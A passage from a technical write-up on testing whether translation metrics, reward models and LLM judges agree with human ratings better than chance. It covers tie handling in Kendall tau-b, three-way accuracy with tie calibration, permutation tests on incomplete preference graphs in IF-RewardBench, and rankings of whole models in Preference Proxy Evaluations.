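A metric can also raise its average tau-b over sentences by giving all translations of a sentence the same score, because tau-b is then undefined and the sentence drops out of the average. Deutsch and colleagues rounded the scores of Metric-X, one of the best metrics in the 2022 contest, into a few equal intervals. Its average tau-b rose by a large margin, because the sentences that dropped out were mostly those with translations of similar quality. The same effect distorted the contest itself. MaTESe beat Metric-X by 0.281 to 0.270, but MaTESe's average covered 773 sentences and Metric-X's covered 1,133. Metric-X scored 0.296 on MaTESe's 773 sentences.

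This loophole affects comparisons between metrics more than tests against chance. A sentence whose scores are all equal still has equal scores after every shuffle, so the observed and shuffled averages cover the same sentences (own reasoning).

### Three-way accuracy on rankings

Deutsch and colleagues propose three-way accuracy as a replacement. It is always defined, and it gives a metric credit for correctly predicting a tie. Their example has six translations with human scores of 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One metric scores them 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, which gets one of the 15 pairs wrong. Another scores them 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which orders all nine untied pairs correctly but misses the six ties. Tau-b is almost the same for both, at 0.78 and 0.77, and the three older WMT versions give the second metric a perfect 1. Three-way accuracy is 0.93 for the first and 0.60 for the second.

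The metric with the higher accuracy provides weaker evidence of better-than-chance agreement with the rater. The first metric's scores can be assigned to the six translations in 30 distinct ways, two of which give at least 14 correct pairs, so p = 0.067. The second metric has no ties and can't score above 0.60. It reaches that maximum in 24 of 720 assignments, so p = 0.033 (own calculation). Three-way accuracy measures how closely a metric reproduces the rater's verdicts, including ties, not how unlikely the result would be by chance.

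*One-Shot Calibration via Model Editing* uses the same score under the name "gated Kendall's tau". Unlike ordinary tau, the score runs from 0 to 1. Its chance level varies from question to question, because the paper pools the answers that people gave with the model's own top answers and ranks any answer missing from one side as tied for last on that side. Suppose people gave two answers in a clear order. If the model ranks the same two, the chance level is 50%. If the model's top two are both different from those, the pool has four answers, each side ties one of the six pairs, and the chance level is 37.5% (own calculation). Before editing, the three language models in the paper score between 0.12 and 0.14, which is below chance, as one would expect on questions that the researchers chose because the model had answered them wrongly.

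### Tie calibration

Three-way accuracy puts most reward models at a disadvantage because their continuous scores are rarely equal. Deutsch and colleagues address this with tie calibration, in which they choose a threshold and count two scores as tied if they differ by less than that amount.

1. List every pair of responses to the same prompt and compute the difference between the two scores, ignoring its sign.
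2. Sort the pairs from the smallest difference to the largest.
3. Start with a threshold of zero and compute the three-way accuracy.
4. Raise the threshold to the next difference in the list, so that one more pair counts as a tie, and compute the accuracy again.
5. After the last pair, keep the threshold with the highest accuracy. All prompts share this one threshold.

In an invented example, a rater compares two responses to each of six prompts and ties three of the pairs. The reward model's score differences are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 on the tied pairs and 0.9, 1.3 and 2.0 on the others. The model orders the pairs with differences of 0.9 and 2.0 correctly and reverses the one with 1.3.

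| Threshold | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts out of 6 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

Calibration picks 0.4 and raises the accuracy from 33% to 83%.

The next table shows the effect on real metrics, for English-to-German in 2022. GEMBA-GPT-4 is a metric that prompts GPT-4 for a score.

| Metric | Pairs it ties | Tau-b | Three-way accuracy | After calibration |
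|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metric-X | 0.7% | 0.270 | 0.325 | 0.605 |
| COMET-22 | 1.3% | 0.258 | 0.325 | 0.594 |
| MaTESe | 71.9% | 0.281 | 0.582 | 0.582 |
| GEMBA-GPT-4 | 69.6% | 0.322 | 0.567 | 0.573 |
| Always "tie" | 100% | 0 | 0.534 | 0.534 |

Without calibration, Metric-X scores far below the metric that always predicts a tie, though well above its chance level of about 0.24 (own calculation). With calibration, it ranks first. GEMBA-GPT-4, which ranked first on tau-b, drops to sixth.

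The gains are less impressive when compared with the last row. A threshold larger than every score difference makes all pairs ties, so calibration can never leave a metric below 0.534. REUSE, which correlated slightly negatively with human ratings (tau-b of −0.074), also ended at 0.534. Metric-X's 0.605 is therefore only seven points above the score for calling every pair a tie, whereas comparing it with 33% would give a lead of 27 points.

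A single accuracy figure can also hide whether a metric is better at predicting ties or at ordering pairs. Deutsch and colleagues therefore suggest reporting precision and recall separately for ties and for ordered pairs. COMET-22 was better at predicting ties than at ordering the other pairs. For Metric-X on Chinese-to-English, the calibrated ties were mostly among high-scoring translations, so the threshold probably worked by picking out pairs in which neither translation had an error.

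### Calibrating inside every shuffle

Calibration uses the rater's labels to choose the threshold, so it fits the data a little even if the scores are random. Deutsch and colleagues calibrate on the same data they use to rank the metrics, and argue that this keeps the comparison fair. That is reasonable for ranking, since every metric benefits in the same way. A test against chance also needs to recalibrate the threshold each time the scores are shuffled, so that the shuffled scores benefit too.

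In the six-prompt example, the null hypothesis implies that the six score differences are equally likely to fall on any of the six pairs and that each has a random sign. There are 20 ways to choose which three differences fall on the tied pairs and 8 combinations of right and wrong on the other three pairs, which gives 160 equally likely outcomes.

If the tester keeps the threshold at 0.4 in every shuffle, the three smallest differences always count as ties. Five or more verdicts are correct only if all three of these differences fall on the tied pairs and at least two of the other pairs are in the right order. Four of the 160 outcomes meet this condition, so p = 4/160 = 0.025.

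If the tester recalibrates the threshold in every shuffle, more outcomes can reach five correct verdicts. For instance, if the differences 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 fall on the tied pairs and the model orders the other three pairs correctly, a threshold of 0.2 gives five correct verdicts. In all, 12 outcomes reach five, so p = 12/160 = 0.075 and the result is no longer significant. Recalibration also raises the chance level from 37.5% with the fixed threshold to 58% (own calculation).

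More data doesn't always solve the problem. If raters tie a third of the pairs, every threshold gives random scores the same expected agreement, and calibration picks the one that happened to agree best with the raters. With many independent pairs, a model without skill would then pass a 5% test at least 24% of the time if the tester kept the observed threshold fixed (own calculation from a random-walk approximation). When the share of ties, h, is far from a third, the best threshold for random scores in a large dataset ties nearly all pairs or almost none, and the calibrated chance level is close to the larger of h and (1 − h)/2.

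The correct procedure for prompts with several responses is to shuffle the scores within each prompt, run the whole calibration on the shuffled data to get a new common threshold, and record the resulting accuracy. Calibration requires little more than sorting, so repeating it 999 times is usually practical.

Alternatively, one can choose the threshold on other data and keep it fixed. This makes recalibration unnecessary, but the threshold may not suit the test data. Deutsch and colleagues tried this with BLEURT-20, another metric, on the 2021 and 2022 contests. For English-to-German, accuracy changed by only about 2% in relative terms. For Chinese-to-English, the 2021 threshold was close to zero and worked badly on the 2022 data, probably because raters had tied 23% of the pairs in the first year and 41% in the second. A badly chosen threshold makes real agreement harder to detect but doesn't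 produce false positives.

### Counting the size of a difference

In *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, Dilanni and Deutsch (2025) criticise three-way accuracy, which one of them helped develop, for treating a tiny preference and a large one alike. Kendall tau has the same weakness. If a rater finds one trivial error in an otherwise perfect translation, a tie becomes an ordered pair, and a metric's correct prediction may then count as wrong.

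Their replacement, Pairwise Difference Pearson, uses the sizes of the differences between scores. For each source text, it subtracts every two human scores, and the corresponding metric scores, in both directions. It then computes one Pearson correlation over the differences from all texts. Small differences have little influence, and ties need no special rule because they are differences of zero. Shuffling the scores within each text leaves the correlation's denominator unchanged and makes its numerator zero on average, so the chance level is exactly 0, whatever the pattern of ties (own calculation).

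The 2024 contest included three deliberately handicapped metrics as a check. Two gave every translation of the same text the same score. On English-to-German, their three-way accuracy was 0.429, just below the 0.431 of BLEU, a long-established metric based on matching words. On the new measure, they scored 0 and BLEU scored 0.151. The third used only the translation, not the source text, so it couldn't measure whether the translation was accurate. It ranked 6th out of 26 on three-way accuracy and 16th on the new measure.

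Nobody knows the true ranking of the metrics, so these results depend on the assumption that handicapped metrics should rank low. A more direct comparison uses two extra sets of ratings that other people gave the same translations in the 2023 contest. The new measure ranked these human ratings first and second among the English-to-German metrics, while three-way accuracy ranked them fifth and eighth.

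Unlike rank measures, the correlation can change considerably because of a single extreme score. Dilanni and Deutsch consider this less serious than sensitivity to random noise, which affected three-way accuracy more than the correlation. They suggest limiting extreme scores, and they also assume that all raters spread their scores similarly. The correlation suits ratings such as HelpSteer2's better than MT-Bench's votes, which record a winner or a tie but not how much better the winner was.

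## Incomplete preference graphs: IF-RewardBench

A preference graph records which responses beat which and leaves the other pairs unordered. This differs from MT-Bench, where voters gave a verdict on every pair they saw, even if the verdict was a tie. *IF-RewardBench*, which researchers at Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI released in March 2026, contains 842 preference graphs, one for each instruction. The average graph has 7.14 responses and 10.86 preferences. Seven responses form 21 pairs, so about half the pairs are unordered.

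### How the benchmark orders responses

The benchmark tests whether judges, including dedicated reward models, can tell how well a response follows its instructions. Each instruction contains an average of 5.38 constraints, such as a limit of 1,000 words or a ban on the word "happy". Of the 842 instructions, 393 are single requests, 202 come at the end of a longer conversation, and 247 include a system prompt, which is a standing instruction that takes priority over the user's requests.

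One language model wrote all eight responses to an instruction, so differences in style between models wouldn't affect the comparison. For instructions that came with a checking script, the script checked which constraints each response met. For the others, two annotators judged this independently and a third person resolved their disagreements.

Under Pareto dominance, response X beats response Y if X meets every constraint that Y meets and at least one more. Counting the constraints each response meets would be simpler and order more pairs, but a response can meet more constraints and still fail one that the other meets, and the count doesn't show which failure matters more.

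Two annotators then checked every preference, and the researchers kept only those that both annotators considered correct and unambiguous. The annotators rejected pairs where both responses broke a constraint but the lower-ranked response broke it less badly. They also rejected pairs that differed a lot in something unrelated, such as writing quality. This step kept 71.2% of the preferences. If the final 9,145 are exactly those kept, the annotators removed about 3,700 (own calculation).

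A pair can therefore be unordered for three reasons. The two responses may meet the same constraints, which makes them truly tied on the instruction. Each may meet a constraint that the other fails. Or one may dominate the other, but the annotators removed that preference. The published data include the verdict on each constraint, so a tester can tell which reason applies.

### Unordered pairs are not ties

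Suppose four responses answer an instruction with three constraints.

| Response | Constraint 1 | Constraint 2 | Constraint 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | met | met | failed |
| B | failed | met | met |
| C | met | failed | failed |
| D | failed | met | failed |

A beats C because both meet constraint 1, but only A meets constraint 2. A and B both beat D for similar reasons. The other three pairs are unordered. For example, B meets two constraints that C fails, but C meets one that B fails.

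As in the earlier partial order, the unordered pairs can't be treated as ties, because then A would tie with B and B with C, yet A beats C. The variance formula for tied ratings only works when ties form separate groups, so it doesn't apply to this graph.

The probability of a perfect match by chance depends on how many linear extensions the graph has, meaning complete rankings that respect every preference in it. Only C or D can come last, because A and B each beat something.

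- If D is last, the other three can go in any order that puts A above C, which allows A, B, C, then A, C, B, and B, A, C.
- If C is last, A and B must both be above D, which allows A, B, D and B, A, D.

That makes five linear extensions out of 24 rankings, so random scores match all three preferences with probability 5/24, or about 0.21. By symmetry, another five rankings reverse all three preferences. Of the remaining 14, seven reverse one preference and seven reverse two.

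| *D* | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rankings | 5 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 24 |

The number of inversions, *D*, has mean 1.5 and variance 13/12. The model from the earlier examples ranks the responses C, A, B, D and inverts only A and C, so p = 12/24 = 0.5.

Ranking the same responses by the number of constraints they meet would give a different test. A and B meet two constraints each, and C and D meet one each, so there are two tied groups and four comparable pairs. For a random ranking, the mean is 2 inversions and the probability of a perfect match is 1/6. The extra comparable pair is B and C, and a tester who uses the counts is claiming that B is better, which the constraint verdicts don't establish.

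The number of preferences doesn't determine the chance distribution either. Each of the following graphs has three preferences among four responses and a mean *D* of 1.5 (own calculation).

| Preferences | Probability of a perfect match | Variance of *D* |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B, C and D | 6/24 | 15/12 |
| A beats C and D, B beats D | 5/24 | 13/12 |
| A beats B and C, B beats C | 4/24 | 11/12 |
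| A beats B, B beats C, C beats D | 1/24 | 5/12 |
| Three independent coin tosses, for comparison | 3/24 | 9/12 |

The first graph is the one-winner case from RewardBench 2. The fourth can't come from Pareto dominance alone, because if A beats B and B beats C, A must also beat C. It could appear if annotators removed the other three preferences. Only one ranking is consistent with the remaining three, although they cover just half of the pairs.

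### The mean and variance for any graph

For small graphs, a computer can go through all the rankings, of which there are 40,320 for eight responses. But testers usually add up inversions over many graphs, and then they need only the mean and variance of each graph's inversion count. Both have simple formulas if the model gives no ties and the graph includes each pair at most once.

Let M be the number of preferences in the graph. A random ranking inverts each one with probability 1/2, so

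mean of *D* = M/2.

The variance depends on which preferences share a response. Each preference contributes 1/4. The covariance between two preferences is the same as for complete rankings, regardless of the rest of the graph. It is +1/12 when they share a response that wins both or loses both, −1/12 when the shared response wins one and loses the other, and 0 when they share no response.

To add them up, take a response with w wins and l losses.

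1. It plays the same role in w(w − 1)/2 + l(l − 1)/2 pairs of preferences and opposite roles in wl pairs.
2. Each covariance counts twice in the variance of a sum, so this response adds [w(w − 1) + l(l − 1) − 2wl]/12.
3. The bracket equals (w − l)² − (w + l).
4. Every preference has one winner and one loser, so the sum of w + l over all responses is 2M.

The total variance is M/4 + [the sum of (w − l)² − 2M]/12, which simplifies to

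variance of *D* = [M + the sum of (w − l)²]/12,

where the sum runs over all responses in the graph (own derivation).

In the four-response example, wins minus losses are 2 for A, 1 for B, −1 for C and −2 for D. Their squares add up to 10, and (3 + 10)/12 = 13/12, as before. In a complete ranking of four, the differences are 3, 1, −1 and −3. Their squares add up to 20, and (6 + 20)/12 = 26/12, again as before.

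The variance is large when some responses nearly always win and others nearly always lose. For example, if one of seven responses beats the other six and a second beats the remaining five, there are 11 preferences, about the average for the benchmark. Wins minus losses are 6 for the best response, 5 − 1 = 4 for the second and −2 for each of the other five. The variance is (11 + 36 + 16 + 20)/12 = 6.92, compared with 11/4 = 2.75 for 11 independent coin tosses.

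A random ranking matches this graph perfectly with probability 1/42, or 0.024, because the best two responses must come first and second in the right order. The probability of at most one inversion is 3/42, or 0.071. Getting 10 of the 11 preferences right on this one instruction is therefore not enough to show that a reward model is better than chance. If the 11 preferences were independent coin tosses, the same result would have p = 12/2,048, or 0.006 (own calculation).

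Another graph with seven responses and 11 preferences could consist of a complete ranking of five responses and a separate pair. Its variance is (11 + 40 + 2)/12 = 4.42, and one random ranking in 240 matches it perfectly. If all 842 graphs had this structure, a test that treated preferences as independent coin tosses would pass about 10% of unskilled models at a nominal 5% threshold. If they all had the first graph's structure, it would pass 15% (own calculation).

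*IF-RewardBench* reports that the longer response wins in 49.35% of preferences and concludes that length doesn't confound the results. If the graphs resemble either of these two examples, the formula gives a chance standard deviation of 0.7 or 0.8 percentage points over all 9,145 preferences, so a judge that always prefers the longer response is within one standard deviation of chance (own calculation).

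### What to shuffle

When comparisons are incomplete, the tester still shuffles the model's scores within each prompt. Unordered pairs need no special treatment because the tester doesn't count them.

Reversing individual preferences at random would be a mistake, because rankings don't produce every combination of right and wrong preferences equally often. In the four-response example, flipping a coin for each of the three preferences gives each of the eight combinations a probability of 1/8. But all three preferences are right in 5 of the 24 possible rankings, while only the preference between A and D is right in one ranking (C, A, D, B). In other graphs, coin flips could also produce cycles.

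*Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (Blumer, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to questions with no right answer. Language models chose between two numbers, two baby names or two fictional cities. Each domain had about 200 items, and each item appeared in only two pairs, so the models compared about 1% of all possible pairs. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the larger number 70% of the time.

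Blumer and colleagues tested whether the models could have ranked the numbers for some reason unrelated to size, with the larger ones benefiting by chance. They simulated such a ranking by putting the items in a random order 25,000 times. Each time, they used the order to decide the same pairs the models had seen and recorded how often the larger number won. The variance formula gives a standard deviation of about 3.9 percentage points for this win rate, compared with 3.5 for independent coin tosses (own calculation, for a typical arrangement of the pairs). The difference is small because each item is in only two pairs. By either figure, 70% is far outside what an unrelated ranking would produce.

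In the same paper, Blumer and colleagues also used random directions to test whether a model's choices were consistent with any ranking at all. They searched for the ranking that contradicted the fewest choices and compared the number of contradictions with those in 50 graphs whose directions they had set at random. Random directions suit this test because the alternative to consistency is a judge with no ranking, which coin tosses describe well. A reward model's scores always form a ranking, so the only question is whether that ranking resembles the raters'.

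The general language models in *IF-RewardBench* fall between these cases. When they judge responses without a list of constraints, they compare every pair, and *IF-RewardBench* converts the results to Elo scores, a type of rating used in chess. The final scores rank the responses without cycles, even though the pairwise verdicts may contain them. If every verdict were a coin toss, no response would be more likely than another to get a high score, so shuffling the final scores still gives a valid test (own reasoning).

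Some incomplete data have a simpler structure. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2020) defines a partial ranking as a complete ranking of some of the items. If a rater ranks only four of seven responses, the chance distribution is the same as for a complete ranking of four, because shuffling scores among all seven still makes every order of the ranked four equally likely.

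Rastogi and colleagues develop tests for whether two groups have the same preferences, such as younger and older people ranking types of sushi. A permutation test of this question would shuffle whole rankings between the groups. Shuffling single comparisons would treat the six pairs from one person's ranking of four items as if six people had supplied them (own reasoning). Rastogi and colleagues also found that people's direct comparisons follow a different distribution from comparisons derived from their ratings. A graph built from ratings or checklists may therefore differ from one built from the same raters' direct comparisons of responses.

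### Tau-b scores on the benchmark

The benchmark scores judges in two ways. In constraint assessment, the judge gets the list of constraints and marks whether the response meets each one. The response's score is the share marked as met. In overall assessment, the judge evaluates the responses without the list. Dedicated reward models can only do overall assessment. The table gives some of the average tau-b values.

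| Judge | Constraint assessment | Overall assessment |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.755 | |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 0.609 | |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.572 | 0.513 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.519 | 0.456 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.422 | 0.270 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.395 | 0.288 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B (reward model) | | 0.133 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2 (reward model) | | 0.124 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward (reward model) | | 0.040 |
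| M-Prometheus-14B (reward model) | | 0.020 |

The best of the eight dedicated reward models averages 0.133, compared with 0.755 for humans. This gap overstates how much worse the reward models are, because the human raters had the list of constraints and the models didn't. General language models also scored lower without the list, Gemini-3-Flash by 0.06 and GLM-4.6 by 0.15. Still, Gemini-3-Flash scored 0.513 without it, much higher than any of the reward models.

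The meaning of these numbers depends on how tau-b treats unordered pairs. The tau-b formula for tied ratings uses the number of pairs tied on each side, which standard statistical functions calculate from two lists of scores. No list of scores can represent the four-response graph, so the benchmark needs its own rule for unordered pairs. *IF-RewardBench* says only that it computes tau-b between a judge's scores and the preference relations in each graph.

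If unordered pairs count as ties, a judge that gives seven responses different scores can reach a tau-b of at most 11/√(11 × 21) = 0.72 on a graph with 11 preferences, even if it gets all 11 right. If unordered pairs are left out, the maximum is 1. The same tau-b therefore corresponds to different accuracies depending on how unordered pairs are treated (own calculation, assuming every graph has this size).

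| Judge | Tau-b | Preferences right if unordered pairs count as ties | Preferences right if they don't count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.513 | 85% | 76% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 0.133 | 59% | 57% |

The human score of 0.755 is above 0.72, but this doesn't establish which rule applies. In constraint assessment, two responses often meet the same number of constraints and get the same score, which makes the divisor in tau-b smaller. For the four-response graph, a judge that assessed every constraint correctly would give A and B equal scores, and C and D equal scores. If unordered pairs count as ties, its tau-b would be 3/√(3 × 4) = 0.87, compared with a maximum of 3/√(3 × 6) = 0.71 for a judge without ties. Its tau-b would still be below 1 because the judge puts B above C and the graph doesn't.

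Under the tie rule, the score also depends on which responses the researchers include. They removed any response that was not part of a preference. Adding one such response back to the seven would leave *D* and its distribution unchanged but lower the maximum tau-b from 0.72 to 0.63 (own calculation).

When judges give ties, the other rule has the same problem as gamma: its divisor changes from shuffle to shuffle. In the earlier example, A beats B and C, and a judge gives one high score and two equal low ones. Tau-b over the two preferences is 1 if A gets the high score and −1/√2, or −0.71, if B or C gets it. The chance level is the average over these three cases, which is −0.14, not 0 (own calculation).

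The public *IF-RewardBench* repository has separate scripts for the constraint assessment and overall assessment metrics. Running those scripts on each shuffle gives the right baseline under either rule. A tester can avoid depending on the rule by counting inversions and using the mean and variance formulas.

### Whether the lowest scores differ from chance

InternLM2-20B-Reward's score of 0.040 and M-Prometheus-14B's score of 0.020 are both close to zero. The average of random scores over 842 graphs would also be close to zero.

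The standard error depends on how much tau-b varies by chance on a single graph. For the two seven-response examples, the standard deviations are 0.28 and 0.35 if unordered pairs count as ties, and 0.38 and 0.48 if they are excluded. The reported averages give equal weight to the three instruction types rather than to each graph, which makes the standard error slightly larger. If all graphs have the same standard deviation, the standard error of the average is 0.036 times that figure (own calculation).

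A tau-b of 0.040 beats chance at the one-sided 5% level if the standard deviation for a single graph is below 0.68. The highest of the four estimates of that standard deviation is 0.48. Even with that estimate, InternLM2's p-value is about 0.01, and its result remains significant after Holm's correction for the 20 judges that did overall assessment.

A tau-b of 0.020 can be distinguished from chance only if the standard deviation is below 0.34, which is in the middle of the estimates. The real graphs vary in size, and small ones are noisier. A graph with two responses and one preference has a standard deviation of 1. The true average standard deviation is therefore likely to be higher than the lowest estimates, and M-Prometheus probably can't be distinguished from chance on these figures.

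These calculations assume that the graphs are independent, the scores contain no ties, and each type's result is a simple average over its graphs. Shuffling the actual scores would avoid guessing the standard deviation.

InternLM2's advantage over chance seems to have little practical value. The researchers also had 15 judges pick the best of eight responses to each of 300 new instructions. InternLM2's picks met 79.8% of the instructions' constraints on average. The picks of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose tau-b in overall assessment was 0.000, met 79.6%, and GPT-5-mini's met 85.7%.

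### Scores below chance

Some judges did far worse than random on one part of the benchmark. Fifty of the 247 instructions with system prompts come from IHEval, which tests whether models follow the right instruction when two conflict. In those instructions, the system prompt often conflicts with the user's request, and under the benchmark's rules the system prompt takes priority.

In one example, the system prompt requires exactly one sentence in double quotation marks. The user asks why Algiers is the best place for a vacation and requests at least two sentences in single quotation marks. One response follows the system prompt and the other follows the user. The first is ranked higher in the preference graph. Gemini-3-Flash also preferred the first, but GPT-5-mini and GLM-4.6 preferred the second. GLM-4.6's stated reason was that the user's request was later and more specific. In another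 example, the system and user prompts required different numbers of bullet points, and all three judges preferred the response that followed the user's prompt.

On these 50 instructions, GLM-4.6 has a tau-b of −0.568, the lowest of the 16 judges with published results. Only Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5-mini are above zero. Random scores can't plausibly explain GLM-4.6's result, which is at least four standard errors below chance (own calculation). Tau-b lies between −1 and 1, so its standard deviation on one graph can't exceed 1, and the standard error over 50 graphs can't exceed about 0.14.

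A judge can score this far below zero only if it can recognise which instructions each response follows. GLM-4.6 mostly can, but it applies the wrong priority. M-Prometheus, which hardly distinguishes good responses from bad ones anywhere, scores only −0.091. If the raters had reversed all their preferences on these instructions, GLM-4.6 would have scored +0.568. Someone who thinks a user's latest formatting request should override the system prompt might well call GLM-4.6 a good judge.

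The subset also changes the benchmark's findings about system prompts. *IF-RewardBench* reports that judges without a list of constraints do much worse on instructions with system prompts than on single requests. The last column below removes the 50 IHEval instructions from the average (own calculation, assuming each graph has equal weight).

| Judge | Single requests | All 247 with system prompts | The 50 from IHEval | The other 197 |
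|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.589 | 0.489 | 0.161 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.521 | 0.410 | 0.211 | 0.46 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.397 | 0.208 | −0.474 | 0.38 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.359 | 0.189 | −0.568 | 0.38 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 0.153 | 0.039 | −0.489 | 0.17 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct | 0.052 | −0.003 | −0.417 | 0.10 |

Without the IHEval instructions, most of these judges do about as well with system prompts as without them, so the difficulty comes mainly from conflicting instructions. It nearly disappears in constraint assessment, where the judge gets a list of the constraints that count. There, GLM-4.6 scores 0.409 on instructions with system prompts and 0.429 on single requests.

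Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct's score of −0.003 is the average of clearly positive agreement on 197 instructions and strongly negative agreement on 50, so a shuffle test on all 247 would not distinguish it from guessing. Separate two-sided tests on the two groups would show both effects. A one-sided test for better-than-chance agreement would give the 50 conflict instructions a p-value close to 1, which is easy to mistake for an ordinary lack of agreement. The usual two-sided p-value is twice the smaller of the two one-sided values.

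## Rankings of whole models: Preference Proxy Evaluations

All the tests so far compared responses to the same prompt. Reward-model scores can also rank the language models that wrote the responses. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024; final version 2025) tests both uses with a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). One part contains 16,038 Chatbot Arena votes on pairs of responses from 20 language models, ranging from GPT-4o to much weaker models such as Starling-LM-7B. The reward model scores both responses in each pair, and the response with the higher score wins. The researchers use these wins to rank the 20 models and compare the result with the ranking from the human votes.

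PPE reports seven measures on these votes.

- Accuracy is the share of votes on which the reward model picks the voter's choice. It leaves out tied votes, so its chance level is 50%.
- The Spearman and Kendall correlations compare the two rankings of the 20 models.
- Row-wise Pearson correlation uses a table of win rates, in which each row shows how often one model beats each of the others. It correlates each row with the same row from the human votes.
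- Separability is the share of model pairs that the reward model's results tell apart with confidence. It involves no human votes, so it isn't a measure of agreement.
- Confidence agreement compares the two orders while allowing for statistical uncertainty.
- The Brier score penalises confident predictions that turn out wrong.

### Shuffling models instead of responses

To test the Kendall correlation, one shuffles the reward model's 20 overall scores among the 20 models. The formula for complete rankings gives tau a standard deviation of 0.16 for n = 20. Passing a one-sided 5% test requires a tau of at least 0.274, which means at most 69 inversions among the 190 pairs of models (own calculation). More votes would make both rankings more precise but wouldn't change this threshold, because the formula depends only on the number of models.

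The models are the right units because a reward model may favour some of them for a reason unrelated to quality, such as their frequent use of bullet points. Each model appears in about 1,600 of the votes, and the same bias could affect the reward model's choice in all of them. If the favoured models happen to be good ones, the reward model will agree with thousands of voters because of a coincidence involving only 20 models. Swapping the two scores within each pair of responses would instead test whether the reward model's individual choices are related to the votes.

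The two tests can disagree. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five general language models judge 4,000 Chatbot Arena votes on nine models. GPT-6 Luna, a low-cost OpenAI model, picked the voter's choice about 54% of the time when it named a winner, which is more than four standard deviations above chance (own calculation from its kappa of 0.05). But its ranking of the nine models had a tau of only 0.17, and random rankings do at least as well 31% of the time. Han and Kim found that Luna favoured Anthropic's models much more than human voters did, and even thousands of votes can't average out that kind of bias. The other four judges had taus of 0.67 or 0.89, well above chance for nine models.

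### Why the test is easy to pass

All 29 reward models and judges in PPE's main results pass the test, including NaiveVerbosityModel, a baseline that appears to do little more than pick the longer response. When the voter chose the shorter response, it agreed only 6% of the time. Its tau is 0.29, with a p-value of about 0.04. Its Spearman correlation is 0.34, below the roughly 0.38 needed at the same significance level, so whether it passes depends on which coefficient is used (own calculation).

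A reward model needs very little skill to pass the test when the models differ widely. Suppose it ranks the three weakest of the 20 models below the rest but otherwise orders the models at random. It gets 3 × 17 = 51 pairs right for certain and half of the other 139 on average, so its mean tau is 51/190 = 0.27, and it passes roughly half the time. A reward model that can only separate the stronger ten from the weaker ten has a mean tau of 100/190 = 0.53, more than three standard deviations above chance (own calculation).

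Published results also depend heavily on which models are in the ranking. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) reports Spearman correlations of 0.97 and 0.996 with human rankings for early chatbots ranging from GPT-4 to LLaMA-13B. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) ranks more recent models, such as o1 and GPT-4.1, and its taus with the human ranking are mostly between 0.43 and 0.54. Spearman correlations are usually higher than taus on the same data, and the two papers use different judges, but neither difference seems large enough to explain the whole gap.

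Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, compute tau only over pairs of models whose human ratings differ by less than a chosen amount. They also leave out pairs whose 95% confidence intervals overlap, because the votes may not show which model is better. Automatic rankings that had a Spearman correlation above 0.9 with Chatbot Arena across all models agreed with it much less on these close pairs.

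A tau computed only over close pairs needs its own baseline. Suppose 20 models are evenly spaced and the tester keeps only the 35 pairs that are two or three places apart. The variance formula for partial orders gives a standard deviation of 0.12, so the 5% threshold is about 0.20. This is lower than the 0.27 for all pairs, but a reward model with crude skill is less likely to reach it. The reward model that can only separate the top ten from the bottom ten is certain to get only five of these pairs right, so its mean tau drops from 0.53 over all pairs to 5/35 = 0.14 (own calculation).

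### Models that the votes don't separate

A ranking from human votes is an estimate. If two models have nearly the same rating, a new set of votes could easily reverse their order, so a reward model shouldn't lose credit for disagreeing with the current one. It is safer to compare the reward model's ranking with a partial order that contains only the pairs the votes can separate.

Every confidence-agreement score that PPE publishes for the full dataset is a multiple of 1/132, so the measure probably covers 132 of the 190 pairs, and the votes can't separate the other 58. By the same reasoning, it probably covers only 24 pairs for French prompts and 19 for Portuguese ones, which have far fewer votes. On the Portuguese prompts, 20 of the 29 reward models and judges have perfect confidence agreement, including NaiveVerbosityModel, whose tau over all 190 pairs there is 0.20 (own calculation).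 Each model is in exactly 19 pairs, so the Portuguese votes may separate just one very good or very bad model from the rest. If so, a random ranking would get all 19 pairs right one time in 20.

The next example has five invented models.

| Model | Rating from votes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| P | 1250 | 1240–1260 |
| Q | 1240 | 1230–1250 |
| R | 1228 | 1218–1238 |
| S | 1200 | 1190–1210 |
| T | 1190 | 1180–1200 |

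The intervals overlap for P and Q, Q and R, and S and T, so these three pairs are unordered. The other seven pairs have a definite order. As in the IF-RewardBench graphs, unordered pairs are not ties.

Suppose one reward model ranks the five Q, P, R, T, S and another ranks them R, P, Q, S, T. Each ranking has two inversions against the full ranking. The first inverts only unresolved pairs, while the second inverts one unresolved pair and one resolved pair, P and R. The score below is the number of concordant pairs minus the number of inversions, divided by M, the number of comparable pairs (own calculation).

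| | All pairs | Resolved pairs only |
|---|---|---|
| M | 10 | 7 |
| Inversions expected by chance | 5 | 3.5 |
| Variance of inversions | 4.17 | 3.25 |
| Q, P, R, T, S: inversions | 2 | 0 |
| Q, P, R, T, S: score | 0.60 | 1 |
| Q, P, R, T, S: p | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| R, P, Q, S, T: inversions | 2 | 1 |
| R, P, Q, S, T: score | 0.60 | 0.71 |
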